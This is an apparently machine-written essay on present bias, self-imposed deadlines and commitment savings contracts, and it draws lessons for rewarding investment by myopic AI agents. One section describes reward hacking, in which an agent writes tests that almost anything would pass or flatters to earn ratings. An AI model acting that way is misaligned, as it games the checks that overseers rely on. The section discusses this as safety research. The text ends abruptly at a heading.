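# Present bias, commitment devices and incentives for human underinvestment, and what they suggest about rewarding investment in short-horizon AI

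## Present bias, short-horizon AI and paying for investment

Present bias is the extra weight people give to the present over all later times. Economists use it to explain why many people study, save and exercise less than they planned to. The plans are often sincere. Someone who intends on Sunday to go to the gym on Monday may prefer on Monday to go on Tuesday, and may then put it off again.

An investment is an action that requires a sacrifice now and brings a benefit later, whether or not it involves money. Studying, saving, exercising, spreading fertilizer on a field and writing good tests before writing software are all investments. Governments, schools and employers have tried many ways of getting people to invest more, and economists have tested several of them in field experiments. A related problem arises in artificial intelligence, where some researchers propose training agents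 that pursue only immediate reward. Such an agent would have no reason of its own to invest, so somebody would have to reward it for doing so.

### The beta-delta model

For much of the twentieth century, economists described choices over time with exponential discounting, a model that *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) traces to Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson. A benefit *t* periods away counts for δ^t of its full value, where δ, the discount factor, is no greater than 1. If δ is 0.99 per week, a benefit worth 100 counts for 99 if it comes next week and about 98 the week after. Each further week takes off the same percentage, so shifting a cost and its benefit by the same amount of time never reverses a choice. A person who decides in March to revise for an exam on the morning of 1 June will still want to revise when that morning comes, unless something has changed in the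 meantime.

Present bias breaks that consistency. The usual way to write it down adds one more factor, beta (β), which marks down everything that is not now:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \cdots)$$

Here *u* is the pleasure or discomfort a person feels in a given period, and *U* is the value the person puts, at time *t*, on the whole stream of these feelings. Beta applies once to the entire future, and delta applies again for each further period. When beta equals 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Phelps and Pollak first used the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and economists later applied it to the successive selves of a single person.

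Suppose a student is considering revising on Thursday evening. The effort is worth −10 to her on the day, the benefit is worth 15 some time later, beta is 0.6 and delta is 1. On Monday both lie in the future, so beta discounts both. The plan is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3, and she intends to revise. On Thursday the effort is in the present and counts in full, while the benefit is still discounted. Revising is now worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so she does not revise, even though she has learned nothing new about the exam or how tiring revision is. Revising on Friday is worth 3 to her on Thursday, just as revising on Thursday was on Monday, so she can put the work off until then and still intend to do it.

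Her response depends on whether she expects this. A naive person believes her later selves will have a beta of 1. On Monday a naive student predicts that Thursday's revision will look worth −10 + 15 = 5, and she is surprised when it does not. A sophisticated person knows her beta and correctly predicts the −1. Many people are probably somewhere in between. A student who believes her beta will be 0.8 knows she has a problem, but she expects Thursday's revision to look worth −10 + 12 = 2, so she still expects to do it.

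Gym memberships show how hard it is to tell naive and sophisticated people apart. *Psychology and Economics* (Schilbach, 2020), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes a study by DellaVigna and Malmendier of three health clubs in the Boston area. Members on a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and went about 4.3 times, or roughly $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10 each time. This suggests they were naive about how much they would exercise, though a sophisticated person might buy the same membership on purpose because it makes each visit free on the day. Sophistication doesn't explain as easily why members who had stopped going kept paying for an average of 2.31 months before they cancelled.

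A sophisticated person has a reason to want a commitment device, a restriction or penalty accepted in advance to bind later choices. Suppose the student gives a friend a deposit on Monday and will lose an amount worth 2 to her if she doesn't revise on Thursday. On Thursday, revising is then worth −1 and skipping is worth −2, so she revises and keeps the deposit. A fully naive student would see no point in the deposit. A partly naive student might do worse than the sophisticated or the fully naive student. If she believes her beta will be 0.65, she expects revising on Thursday to look worth −0.25 and may think a penalty of 0.5 is enough. On Thursday she prefers losing 0.5 to a net loss of 1 from revising, so she pays the penalty and does not revise.

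People sometimes choose such arrangements in the field. Schilbach describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data-entry workers in India could set themselves a daily target. Workers who reached it got the ordinary piece rate, and those who fell short got half that rate. Setting a target could only lower their pay for a given amount of work, but workers chose to do so 36% of the time. The offer raised output by 2.3%, about as much as an 18% rise in the piece rate would have.

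When the student skips revision on Thursday, she takes away a benefit worth 15 to her later self but counts it as only 9. Economists call the uncounted 6 an internality, meaning harm that a person's choice does to their later self and that they do not take into account. The word is modelled on externality, such as the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours. Just as a government can tax smoke, a payer can reward revision. A corrective payment is a payment for investing that makes up for the weight the investor fails to give to the future. For this student, any immediate reward worth slightly more than 1 would be enough to make her revise.

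However, calling the 6 a cost that she ought to have counted assumes that Monday's judgement is right and Thursday's is wrong. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused preferences" partly because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake, and they list the choice of welfare standard among the field's open questions.

Their term is also broader. People are present-focused if they are more likely to pick the immediately enjoyable option when choosing for now than when choosing for a later date. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, people who had recently eaten chose a snack for the following week, and 26% picked an unhealthy one. A week later the experimenters let them choose again on the spot, and 70% picked an unhealthy one. Present bias would produce that switch, but so would other mechanisms that Ericson and Laibson review. People may find it painful to resist a chocolate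 bar within reach, perceive distant benefits less clearly, or doubt that promised benefits will arrive.

These explanations differ on whether people want to commit themselves in advance. Sophisticated present-biased people do, but fully naive ones don't, and neither do people whose only trouble is that they see the future imprecisely, since a commitment wouldn't help them. Ericson and Laibson add that uncertainty can deter even a fully sophisticated person, who may not want to be bound on a day when she turns out to be ill. Low take-up of a commitment device is therefore weak evidence that people have no trouble investing. They may have a problem they can't see, or one that a commitment wouldn't fix.

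### How large present bias is

The size of beta matters a good deal, and estimates of it have changed over time. One common method, the convex time budget, asks people to divide a sum between an earlier and a later date at several interest rates. The earlier date is today in some questions and weeks away in others. If people take more at the earlier date when it is today than when it is weeks away, their beta is below 1.

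Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 such estimates from 28 articles. About three quarters were below 1. After adjusting for multiple estimates from the same study, the average was roughly 0.95. For choices about money it was 0.98, statistically indistinguishable from 1, which would mean no present bias. For choices about effort, where subjects divided dull tasks between two dates, it was 0.88. The effort figure comes from 24 estimates in nine studies, which showed stronger signs of selective reporting. Two methods of correcting for this gave 0.90 and 0.93, and a third gave 0.99, again indistinguishable from 1.

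People show less present bias over money than over effort because the beta-delta model concerns pleasure and discomfort at the moment people feel them, and receiving money is not such a moment. Ericson and Laibson note that American households spent only 20 to 40% of a tax rebate on non-durable goods in the three months after receiving it. A person with some money in the bank can buy much the same lunch whether $20 arrives today or next week. Dull work, by contrast, is unpleasant while people are doing it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger measured both in one study and estimated beta at 0.97 for money and 0.89 for effort.

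*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is broader, covering 86 studies without restriction to one method. It estimates beta for money at 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), and at 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards that people consume directly. An earlier draft, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), covered 62 papers and reported 0.87 for money after a correction and 0.66 for other rewards. Estimates of present bias have become smaller as the evidence has grown, but the bias has not disappeared.

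Standard experiments may understate present bias. To stop subjects from using one decision to offset another, experimenters usually ask for many decisions and carry out one at random, so each choice has only a small chance of mattering. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, tested whether this weakens the pull of the present. Workers divided a set of tasks (counting zeros in strings of digits) between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, with the work in front of them. When each choice had a 10% chance of taking effect, estimated beta was 1.009, which indicates no present bias. When workers knew on the first Wednesday that their choice would be carried out, it was 0.581.

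That is a very large gap, and it comes from one experiment. Its ordinary condition also showed less present bias than effort studies show on average, which widens the contrast. Still, earlier work found a difference in the same direction. Reddinger describes a study by Keren and Roelofsma with hypothetical money, in which 82% of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 39% did when each sum had a 50% chance of being paid. Most real decisions about whether to study or exercise tonight are like the certain condition, because whatever a person chooses is what happens.

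If delta is 1, a student will bear a cost of 10 this evening only if the later benefit exceeds 10 divided by beta.

| Estimate | Beta | Later benefit needed to justify a cost of 10 today |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, money | 0.98 | 10.2 |
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.94 | 10.7 |
| Imai and colleagues, effort, before correction | 0.88 | 11.4 |
| Cheung and colleagues, rewards other than money | 0.75 | 13.3 |
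| The student in the example | 0.60 | 16.7 |
| Reddinger, effort, choice certain to take effect | 0.58 | 17.2 |

With a beta of 0.75 the student would have revised, since −10 + 0.75 × 15 is 1.25. Present bias of the size reported in the meta-analyses therefore stops people only from making investments that are barely worthwhile. If someone passes up an investment that would return double what they put in, either their beta is far below the average or something else, such as a lack of cash or information, is stopping them. Some people's beta may well be that low. Ericson and Laibson cite Paserman's job-search estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 for workers on low and moderate wages and about 0.9 for those on high wages.

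### An AI agent with a horizon of one step

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning: they score the agent's actions with a numerical reward and adjust the agent so that its rewards go up. Ordinarily the quantity to maximize is the reward for the current action plus all the rewards expected afterwards, with a discount factor, gamma, that does the job delta does for people. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, study what happens when gamma is zero. The training then favours whichever action *a* earns the highest immediate reward in the current state *s*:

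$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\; r(s, a)$$

This is a horizon-one agent, an agent trained to maximize only the reward of its next action. Researchers also call it myopic.

The case for building a horizon-one agent is that it avoids some kinds of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that the designer did not want. Some hacks take several steps. For example, if an agent writes the tests for a program and later earns reward when its program passes them, it does well by writing tests that almost anything would pass. The usual remedy is for a human to notice the hack and change the reward, which fails when no human can follow the strategy. A horizon-one agent has no reason to plan toward the later reward, so the protection does not depend on anyone detecting the hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that an ordinary agent has an incentive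 to control every later state and reward when it acts, while a myopic agent has none beyond the current step.

Myopic training does not prevent one-step hacks, such as a flattering answer that earns a high rating. It also does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, and a model may carry over longer plans from other parts of its training. Myopic training only removes the incentive to plan ahead that reinforcement learning would otherwise supply.

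The drawback is that a short horizon removes the incentive for honest investment as well as for scheming. Thorough tests, like easy ones, take effort at one step and bring a benefit at a later one. The student's action, a loss of 10 now for a gain of 15 later, is worth −10 to a horizon-one agent, whereas the student valued it at −1. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that agents trained their way will not discover strategies that are excellent but beyond human understanding, and they do not recommend the method for today's systems because the risks from those systems are limited. Developers have mostly trained their systems over longer horizons instead.

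If someone deployed a horizon-one agent, an overseer could compensate for its disregard of future reward by immediately rewarding actions that seem likely to be useful later. This is called an approval reward, and it resembles a school paying a child to read a book. Governments, schools and employers have a long record of successes and failures in rewarding people for investing, which may suggest how to reward investment in an AI system that optimizes only near-term reward.

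Economists have tested different tools for encouraging people to invest. Some bind the investor, such as deadlines and commitment devices. Subsidies lower the cost of investing, and their effect can depend heavily on when they are offered. Other schemes pay for inputs, such as reading a book, or for outputs, such as a grade. Defaults set what happens if a person does nothing. Several of these tools depend on the investor having once made a better plan and wanting help keeping to it. The student had such a plan on Monday, but a horizon-one agent never has one, because it gives later reward no weight.

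## Deadlines that students set for themselves

A deadline with a penalty, such as lost marks for a late essay, is a simple commitment device. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reports the best-known experiments on such deadlines. They tested whether people would set these deadlines for themselves, whether the deadlines would improve their work, and whether people would choose the best dates.

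The researchers first tried the idea in a 14-week course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Twenty-eight students each chose binding due dates for three short papers. On average, the dates fell 33, 20 and 10 days before the end of the course. The students may have chosen early dates just to spread out their work, so the researchers asked another 22 students to choose a date for a single paper. These students chose a date 42 days before the end on average.

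### Two classes and sixty proofreaders

The first full study involved 99 professionals taking a semester-long executive course at MIT. One section, of 48 students, had fixed deadlines for three papers, one at the end of each third of the course. The other section, of 51, chose their own deadlines, which they announced before the second lecture and could not change. Each day's delay lowered the paper's grade by 1%. The instructor gave no grades or feedback until the course was over, so students gained nothing by committing to an early date rather than privately planning to finish early.

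Someone with no tendency to procrastinate would therefore have chosen the last day for all three papers. Only 12 students did, 27% of those with recorded choices. On average, students chose dates 42, 26 and 10 days before the end. But the section with imposed deadlines got better grades, averaging 88.8 against 85.7 on the papers and 86 against 77 on a final project due on the last day. Ariely and Wertenbroch suggest that students who had scheduled their papers late had too little time left for the project.

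This study could not show whether choosing deadlines was better than having none, because both sections had deadlines during the term. The second study added that comparison. The researchers advertised for proofreaders at MIT and recruited 60 students, about 20 for each of three conditions. Each student had three weeks to correct three computer-generated texts of about ten pages, which were grammatical but meaningless and contained 100 planted errors each. Students earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for every day a text was late. One group had to submit a text every seven days, students in another chose their own three dates, and the last group had a single deadline for all three texts at the end.

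The students with imposed weekly deadlines found the most errors, submitted with the least delay and earned the most. Those who chose their own dates came next, and those with only a final deadline came last. Ariely and Wertenbroch show the averages only in a bar chart, but they report that all the differences were significant at the 1% level. The students with weekly deadlines estimated that they spent 84 minutes on the work, compared with 70 for those who chose their own dates and 51 for those with only a final deadline. The students with weekly deadlines also liked the task least.

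### How much the first experiments could establish

The strongest result is that people accept limits that can only count against them. The proofreaders, like the executives, spread out their deadlines although they could have chosen the last day for everything. The second study also gave good reason to think that deadlines help, since students were, in effect, assigned at random to have them or not.

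The reason self-chosen dates did worse than imposed ones is less clear. Ariely and Wertenbroch attribute it to poor timing. When they compared the imposed group only with people who had chosen roughly even spacing, the gap shrank by 59% for students' paper grades and by 79% for errors found by proofreaders. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant. If they are right, the students were partly naive.

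However, those students chose even spacing themselves, and people who plan their work evenly may be better organized in other ways. The gap would then have shrunk even if dates made no difference. Only ten proofreaders chose even spacing, and a comparison with so few people can easily miss a real difference. A better test would randomly assign some people the dates that others had chosen. Ariely and Wertenbroch left open whether the students misjudged themselves, found it hard to work out good dates, or deliberately gave up some control to keep some flexibility.

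The samples were also small. The first study had 99 students but randomly assigned them as two whole sections, so any other difference between the sections could have produced the gap in grades. The programme's records showed no difference in overall academic performance between the sections, which slightly reduces this concern. The second study randomized individuals, but with about 20 in each group it could reliably detect only large effects.

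### Harder deadlines

Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and online experiments on self-control*, tested deadlines on a longer task. They offered students at the University of California at Santa Barbara $95 for 75 hours of study in a monitored library room over five weeks. That is about $1.27 an hour, so the students needed other reasons to study too. Half had only the final target. The other half also had weekly targets of 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second and so on, and lost the whole $95 if they missed one.

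In the 2010 working paper *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, 22 of the 36 students without weekly targets finished (61.1%), compared with 15 of the 38 with them (39.5%). The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.062). Everyone at a given introductory meeting had the same rules, which is the same weakness as in the study of the two MIT sections.

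Burger and colleagues found that 14 of the 36 students without weekly targets (38.9%) would have met them anyway, almost exactly the success rate of the students who had the targets. Another eight fell behind at some point but still finished. The weekly targets therefore don't seem to have made students work sooner, and they took the reward away from students who would have caught up. They may also have discouraged some students from starting, because nine of the 38 students with targets never logged an hour, compared with two of the 36 without.

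Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, let students choose their own deadlines, as Ariely and Wertenbroch had. Bisin and Hyndman paid students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. In the main version, 197 students had two weeks to complete up to three lists at $15 each. Students earned nothing for a list that missed its deadline.

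Many students still wanted deadlines, with 33% to 62% setting an early one for the first list, depending on the session. But students who could set their own deadlines completed 36.8% of their lists, compared with 40.6% for students with imposed deadlines and 47.0% for students with only the final deadline. The gap between the self-chosen deadlines and the single final one was significant at the 5% level. In a smaller version with one list and one week, students who could set a deadline did better than those who couldn't (57.1% against 45.6%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

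Overconfidence seems to have caused much of the trouble. Students estimated that they had an 83 to 90% chance of finishing all three lists. Many started close to the deadline, made a mistake in the list, and ran out of time to find it. Students who began a few hours before a deadline finished less than half the time, while those who began at least a week ahead finished 70% of the time or more. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of student who starts early. Of the students who gave up on the first list, 92% made no attempt at the second.

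Bisin and Hyndman conclude that a deadline commits a person to act, but also removes the option of waiting for a more convenient day and makes overconfidence more harmful. The last two effects can outweigh the first. They also report that the students they classed as present-biased procrastinated when they had a single list but kept pace with everyone else when they had three. This finding is weaker than it sounds because they classed students as present-biased if the students' survey answers resembled those of students who set deadlines.

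### Repeating the proofreading study

Neither of these experiments was a fair test of Ariely and Wertenbroch's result. Losing $95 is a much harsher penalty than losing $1 a day, and an unfinished list earned nothing, whereas a careless proofreader still earned something. The same two economists, Hyndman and Bisin, therefore repeated the proofreading study as closely as they could in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2025). They recruited 124 participants and registered their methods before collecting data. They used the same text generator, planted 100 errors in each text and kept the three-week limit.

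About nine in ten of the participants who could set deadlines still did so, on average 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But the deadlines made no detectable difference to the number of errors found, the days of delay or the payment. The differences between groups were smaller than chance alone would typically produce. A run in 2024 with 120 participants gave the same result. *Psychological Science*, which carried the original article, published the replication in July 2026.

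In their replication, Hyndman and Bisin doubled the rates to 20 cents an error and $2 a day, added a $10 participation fee, and moved the work online, with measures to make it hard to run the texts through a spelling checker. They had to reconstruct the procedure because neither original researcher could supply the instructions. The biggest difference was in how much of the work people submitted. All the proofreaders in the original study apparently submitted all three texts, but in the replication even the group with imposed deadlines, which submitted the most, handed in only 52%. The replication had enough participants to detect effects as large as those in 2002, but it could have missed a modest benefit from deadlines, especially with so many people dropping out.

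Questions also remain about the original data. Hyndman and Bisin point out that the payment rule does not reproduce the average earnings in the published chart, and that under it many participants should have lost money. Ariely told them in 2014 that, as far as he remembered, the problem had never come up. A June 2024 draft of *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* also included an analysis of the original data, which Ariely had sent them in 2006. In those data, the number of errors a person found in one text poorly predicted the number they found in the next, whereas in the replication it predicted it very well. The draft does not explain the difference, and the 2025 version omits the analysis because Ariely refused permission to include it. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about the 2002 result, but it doesn't show what, if anything, went wrong.

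| Experiment | Cost of missing a deadline | Imposed deadlines along the way | Self-chosen deadlines | Final deadline only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, course papers | 1% of the grade per day | Average grade 88.8 | Average grade 85.7 | Not tested |
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, proofreading | $1 per day | Most errors found | In between | Fewest errors found |
| Burger and colleagues, library study | The whole $95 | 39.5% finished | Not tested | 61.1% finished |
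| Bisin and Hyndman, three word lists | $15 for that list | 40.6% of lists finished | 36.8% of lists finished | 47.0% of lists finished |
| Hyndman and Bisin, proofreading | $2 per day | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The finding that people are willing to set themselves deadlines has replicated well, but the finding that those deadlines help them has not. The two are easy to confuse because people who ask for a commitment device seem to know what would help them, but the students with the word lists asked for deadlines and did worse.

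Other kinds of commitment may work better. *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?* (Patterson, 2018) tested software that let students in a free online course set limits in advance on their time on distracting websites. Students given this software spent 24% more time on the course than a control group, were 40% more likely to complete it, and earned grades 0.29 standard deviations higher. Software that reminded students about lost time, or blocked distracting sites while they worked, had no detectable effect. A limit on distractions leaves students free to choose when to study, so a busy week doesn't disqualify them as it did in the library experiment. However, this is a single trial, and it didn't test deadlines.

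### Deadlines that nobody asked for

Voluntary deadlines affect only the people who choose to set them, and in the word-list experiment about half the students set none. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) asks why few people buy commitment devices if present bias is common. Part of his answer is that schools and employers already impose the constraints, which he calls private paternalism. Universities set essay deadlines and exams, and employers set working hours and penalize lateness.

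Students and workers can benefit from these rules without understanding them. A student may choose a university because its graduates do well, without realizing that its deadlines are part of the reason. She gets the commitment device along with everything else the university offers, even though she would have turned it down if it were offered separately.

The deadline experiments do not test this idea directly, because the researchers gave every participant a final deadline and varied only the deadlines before it. The results suggest that adding many strict deadlines along the way can shut out people who would have caught up. They do not show how much the students would have done without a final deadline.

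## Locked savings accounts in the Philippines and the limits of voluntary commitment

A bank can help people commit to saving by locking up their money at their request. In 2003 the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, began offering some clients an account from which they could not withdraw until they reached a date or balance of their choice. It paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account, so the lock was its only advantage. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed the account, called SEED ("Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits"), with the bank and report a randomized trial of it in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006).

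Nearly half of the people who opened an account were saving for Christmas, a birthday or another celebration, and a fifth for education. They could not change their goal afterwards, and the bank released the money early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. But they did not have to make another deposit after the first. The bank offered automatic transfers into the account, and only two clients signed up.

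The trial covered 1,777 people who had answered a household survey. The researchers randomly assigned 842 of them to the SEED group, 469 to a control group and 466 to a marketing group. Bank marketers visited the marketing group at home or at work and helped them set savings goals, using the same script as for the SEED group, but never offered them the new account. Comparing the SEED and marketing groups matters because a personal visit from the bank might itself make people save more.

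Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted. The survey had asked people to choose between 200 pesos (about $4) today and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27% were less patient in the first choice than in the second, as a present-biased person would be. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account than otherwise similar women. For men, the gap was 4.6 points and could easily have been due to chance.

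The link between present bias and wanting the account is weaker than it looks. The women's result was significant only at the 10% level, and similar questions about rice and ice cream did not reliably predict who would accept. About 20% of people reversed their choices in the direction opposite to present bias, which Ashraf and colleagues think was mostly noise. Some women may also have wanted to protect money from relatives. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reserves the term "commitment device" for arrangements that people make to control themselves, which would exclude this use of the account. Married women were no more likely than single women to accept, which is some evidence that husbands were not the reason, but single women in the region often live with their extended families and may also have had relatives to protect money from.

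### What the account did to savings

After a year, balances in the SEED group had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, or roughly 80% of the average client's starting balance. The 411 pesos is an average over everyone in the SEED group, only 24% of whom had opened an account. If the offer made no difference to the others, the average gain among people who accepted was about 411 ÷ 0.24, or 1,715 pesos.

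Both figures are imprecise. The 411 pesos was significant only at the 10% level, and the 288-peso difference from the marketing group was not significant. A few large savers can change an average like this a lot, so the researchers also counted the people whose balances grew by more than 20%. On that measure, the SEED group was ahead of the control group by 10.1 percentage points and of the marketing group by 6.4, both significant differences. The account therefore probably did more than a visit alone, though it's hard to say how much more.

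Most of the gain came from people who had not been using their bank accounts before the trial. Clients who were already active savers gained roughly nothing. Even among those who opened a SEED account, half still had only the 100-peso opening deposit a year later, and just six of the 62 who had set a target sum had reached it. But owners left their money in 109 of the 110 date-based accounts that reached the end of their term. They may have valued the lock or not got round to moving the money.

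The researchers found no sign that people had moved the new savings from outside the bank. But over two and a half years, the increase shrank to 33% and was no longer statistically significant.

### A deposit that smokers could lose

People with a SEED account could lose access to their money for a while, but not the money itself. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher commitment at the same bank. In 2006 and 2007, marketers approached smokers on the street and offered some of them a contract to quit. Those who signed put at least 50 pesos (about $1) into an account that paid no interest, and for six months they could add money but not withdraw it. They then took a urine test for traces of nicotine. Anyone who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

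Of the 781 smokers who were offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed it. About 66% of them said they tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51% of those who refused. This suggests the contract attracted people who knew they had a problem, but the difference was less clear once the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

The offer raised the share of smokers who passed a surprise test at 12 months by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on how the researchers counted people who weren't tested. In the control group, 9 to 15% passed. The 12-month test is more informative than the six-month one because smokers had only a day or two's notice and no longer had a deposit at stake. Smokers could pass the six-month test by abstaining for a few days.

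However, 54 of the 83 people who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They had deposited 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed, so many had stopped adding money well before the test. At 12 months, seven of the 54 passed, compared with 14 of the 29 who had passed at six months. Some of the people who lost money may still have smoked less, but a failure rate of about two thirds is high for volunteers who were unusually optimistic about quitting.

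It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the deposit. A bank employee visited most clients every week to collect money, which was convenient and may have put social pressure on them to stop smoking. When the offer included these visits, 11.9% of smokers signed, compared with 4.3% when it didn't. Karlan and Zinman disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website offering commitment contracts, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

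### When people choose too small a penalty

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a savings account with a penalty for missing deposits. The 913 participants lived in low-income areas of Mindanao near branches of another rural bank, and each had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. They all drew up a savings plan with a marketer and received a free ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. Marketers then offered a random half an account that made the plan binding. Those who accepted had to deposit a fixed amount every week or fortnight, and if they defaulted they paid a penalty to charity, the size of which they had chosen when they signed. Another quarter of the participants could open a locked account like SEED, and the last quarter received no further offer.

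The instalment account worked best on average. By the date they needed the money, people offered this account had saved 429 pesos more than the control group, while people offered a locked account had saved 148 pesos more. But 55% of clients with an instalment account defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Over half of the defaulters stopped making deposits immediately after opening the account, so few had extra savings to offset the penalty.

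John explains this with a model in which people pick a penalty by predicting how their later selves will behave. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 pesos this month and 1,000 next month. She wants to buy something that costs 1,600 pesos and is worth 2,000 to her, so she must save 600 this month. If she does, next month will be worth 2,000 to her instead of 1,000. Before the first month begins, this looks like a good plan, with a net gain of 400. Once it begins, she weighs 600 pesos now against a gain of 1,000 that beta discounts. With a beta of 0.5, the gain is worth only 500, so she needs to lose at least 100 by not saving. For any beta, the smallest penalty that works is

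$$D_{\min} = 600 - 1000\,\beta$$

The trouble is that she will put her predicted beta into this formula, not her real one.

| What she believes her beta to be (it is really 0.5) | Penalty she chooses | What happens | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | She saves and buys the item | +400 |
| 0.55 | 50 | She doesn't save and pays the penalty | −50 |
| 1 | None, since she expects to save anyway | She doesn't save | 0 |

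A small misjudgement can turn a gain of 400 into a loss, as it did for the partly naive student whose deposit was too small.

The model also explains why some people who know how present-biased they are refuse such plans. Suppose the woman has a 40% chance each month of losing that month's income, in which case she can't buy the item. If she loses the first month's income, she also has to pay the penalty. She has only a 36% chance of receiving both months' income, so the plan's expected gain is 0.36 × 400 = 144 pesos. With a beta of 0.2, she would need a penalty of 432 pesos to make herself save. A 40% chance of paying it through bad luck is an expected cost of 173 pesos, so she refuses. If she wrongly believes her beta is 0.5, she thinks a penalty of 180 pesos will be enough. The expected cost then seems to be only 72 pesos, so she signs and later defaults.

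John tested this by combining survey measures of how present-biased people's choices were and how tempted they said they felt. Among people with similar present bias, those who seemed more aware of it were less likely to open the account, but the ones who did open it chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Present bias alone predicted who would default but not who would sign up, whereas in the SEED trial it predicted sign-up among women.

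These are rough measures of self-knowledge, and other things could have caused the defaults. People may have been too optimistic about their incomes, forgotten the deposits, argued with their families over money, or given in to a persuasive marketer. Bad luck is a less likely explanation, because clients tended either to stop at once or to complete the whole plan, whereas illnesses and lost jobs would have stopped people at various points.

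Even a penalty that works can do harm. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a runner who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile run. If the penalty is too weak, she walks and loses the money. But if she underestimated the pain when she made the promise, the penalty may also keep her running after she has better information and ought to stop.

### Why few people sign up

Usually only a minority of people accept contracts of this kind. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a list by Carrera and colleagues (2022) of 14 studies of commitment contracts with penalties, in which take-up ranged from 11% to 73% and averaged 22%. John also collected figures on how many people kept to their commitments after accepting them.

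| Commitment | Accepted | Kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, locked savings | 28% | 50% made a deposit after the first |
| Giné and colleagues, smoking deposit | 11% | 35% passed the six-month test |
| John, savings instalments | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| John, locked savings | 42% | 21% made a deposit after the first |
| Kaur and colleagues, data-entry targets | 36% | 97% of targets met |

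The data-entry workers did much better than the others. They set themselves modest targets, and the penalty for missing one was large, at half of the day's pay. Because the penalty was fixed for them, they couldn't choose one that was too small, as John's clients did.

A person who knows she is present-biased may still be right to refuse a commitment. Suppose a student with a beta of 0.6 has an essay to write. Each day is equally likely to be quiet, when the essay would take 2 units of effort, or busy, when it would take 12. Each day of delay loses her marks worth 1 unit. On a quiet day she writes the essay, because the next quiet day is two days away on average, and by then the effort and lost marks would total 4, or 2.4 after discounting. On a busy day she waits. Her total averages 3, with 2 for the effort and 1 for the delay. If she had committed to writing it on the first day, the total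 would average 7, because half the time that day would be busy.

Commitment becomes worthwhile if delay costs more. If each day of delay costs 6, waiting on a busy day costs 14 on average, compared with 12 for writing the essay immediately. But she discounts the 14 to 8.4, so she waits anyway. Her cost now averages 8, compared with 7 if she binds herself to the first day. Commitment saves her only 1, so she would refuse it if the fee were higher than that. A naive student would refuse even a free commitment, since she expects to write the essay on the first day whether it is busy or not.

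Fewer people choose to commit themselves when they have to pay for it. In Schilbach's study of drinking, which John cites, 49% of people chose to make their payments depend on a blood-alcohol test when this was free, but only 32% did when they had to give up money for it. In an experiment by Toussaert, 38% of people chose to block a tempting distraction from a dull task when blocking it was free, and 26% did when it wasn't.

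People may also accept a commitment for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge, so a take-up rate of 28% does not mean that 28% of people are sophisticated. According to DiTraglia and colleagues, Carrera and colleagues found that people overestimated how often they would go to the gym, and that those with more present bias were hardly more likely to choose a commitment. Some people may choose almost at random, or find it awkward to refuse someone who is encouraging them to do something that would benefit them. Awkwardness is a particular worry in the Philippine trials, where a marketer made the offer in person. Confusion about the terms is less of a problem, at least in the smoking study, where more than 90% of the people the researchers checked could accurately describe the contract.

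### Borrowers who refused a cheaper loan

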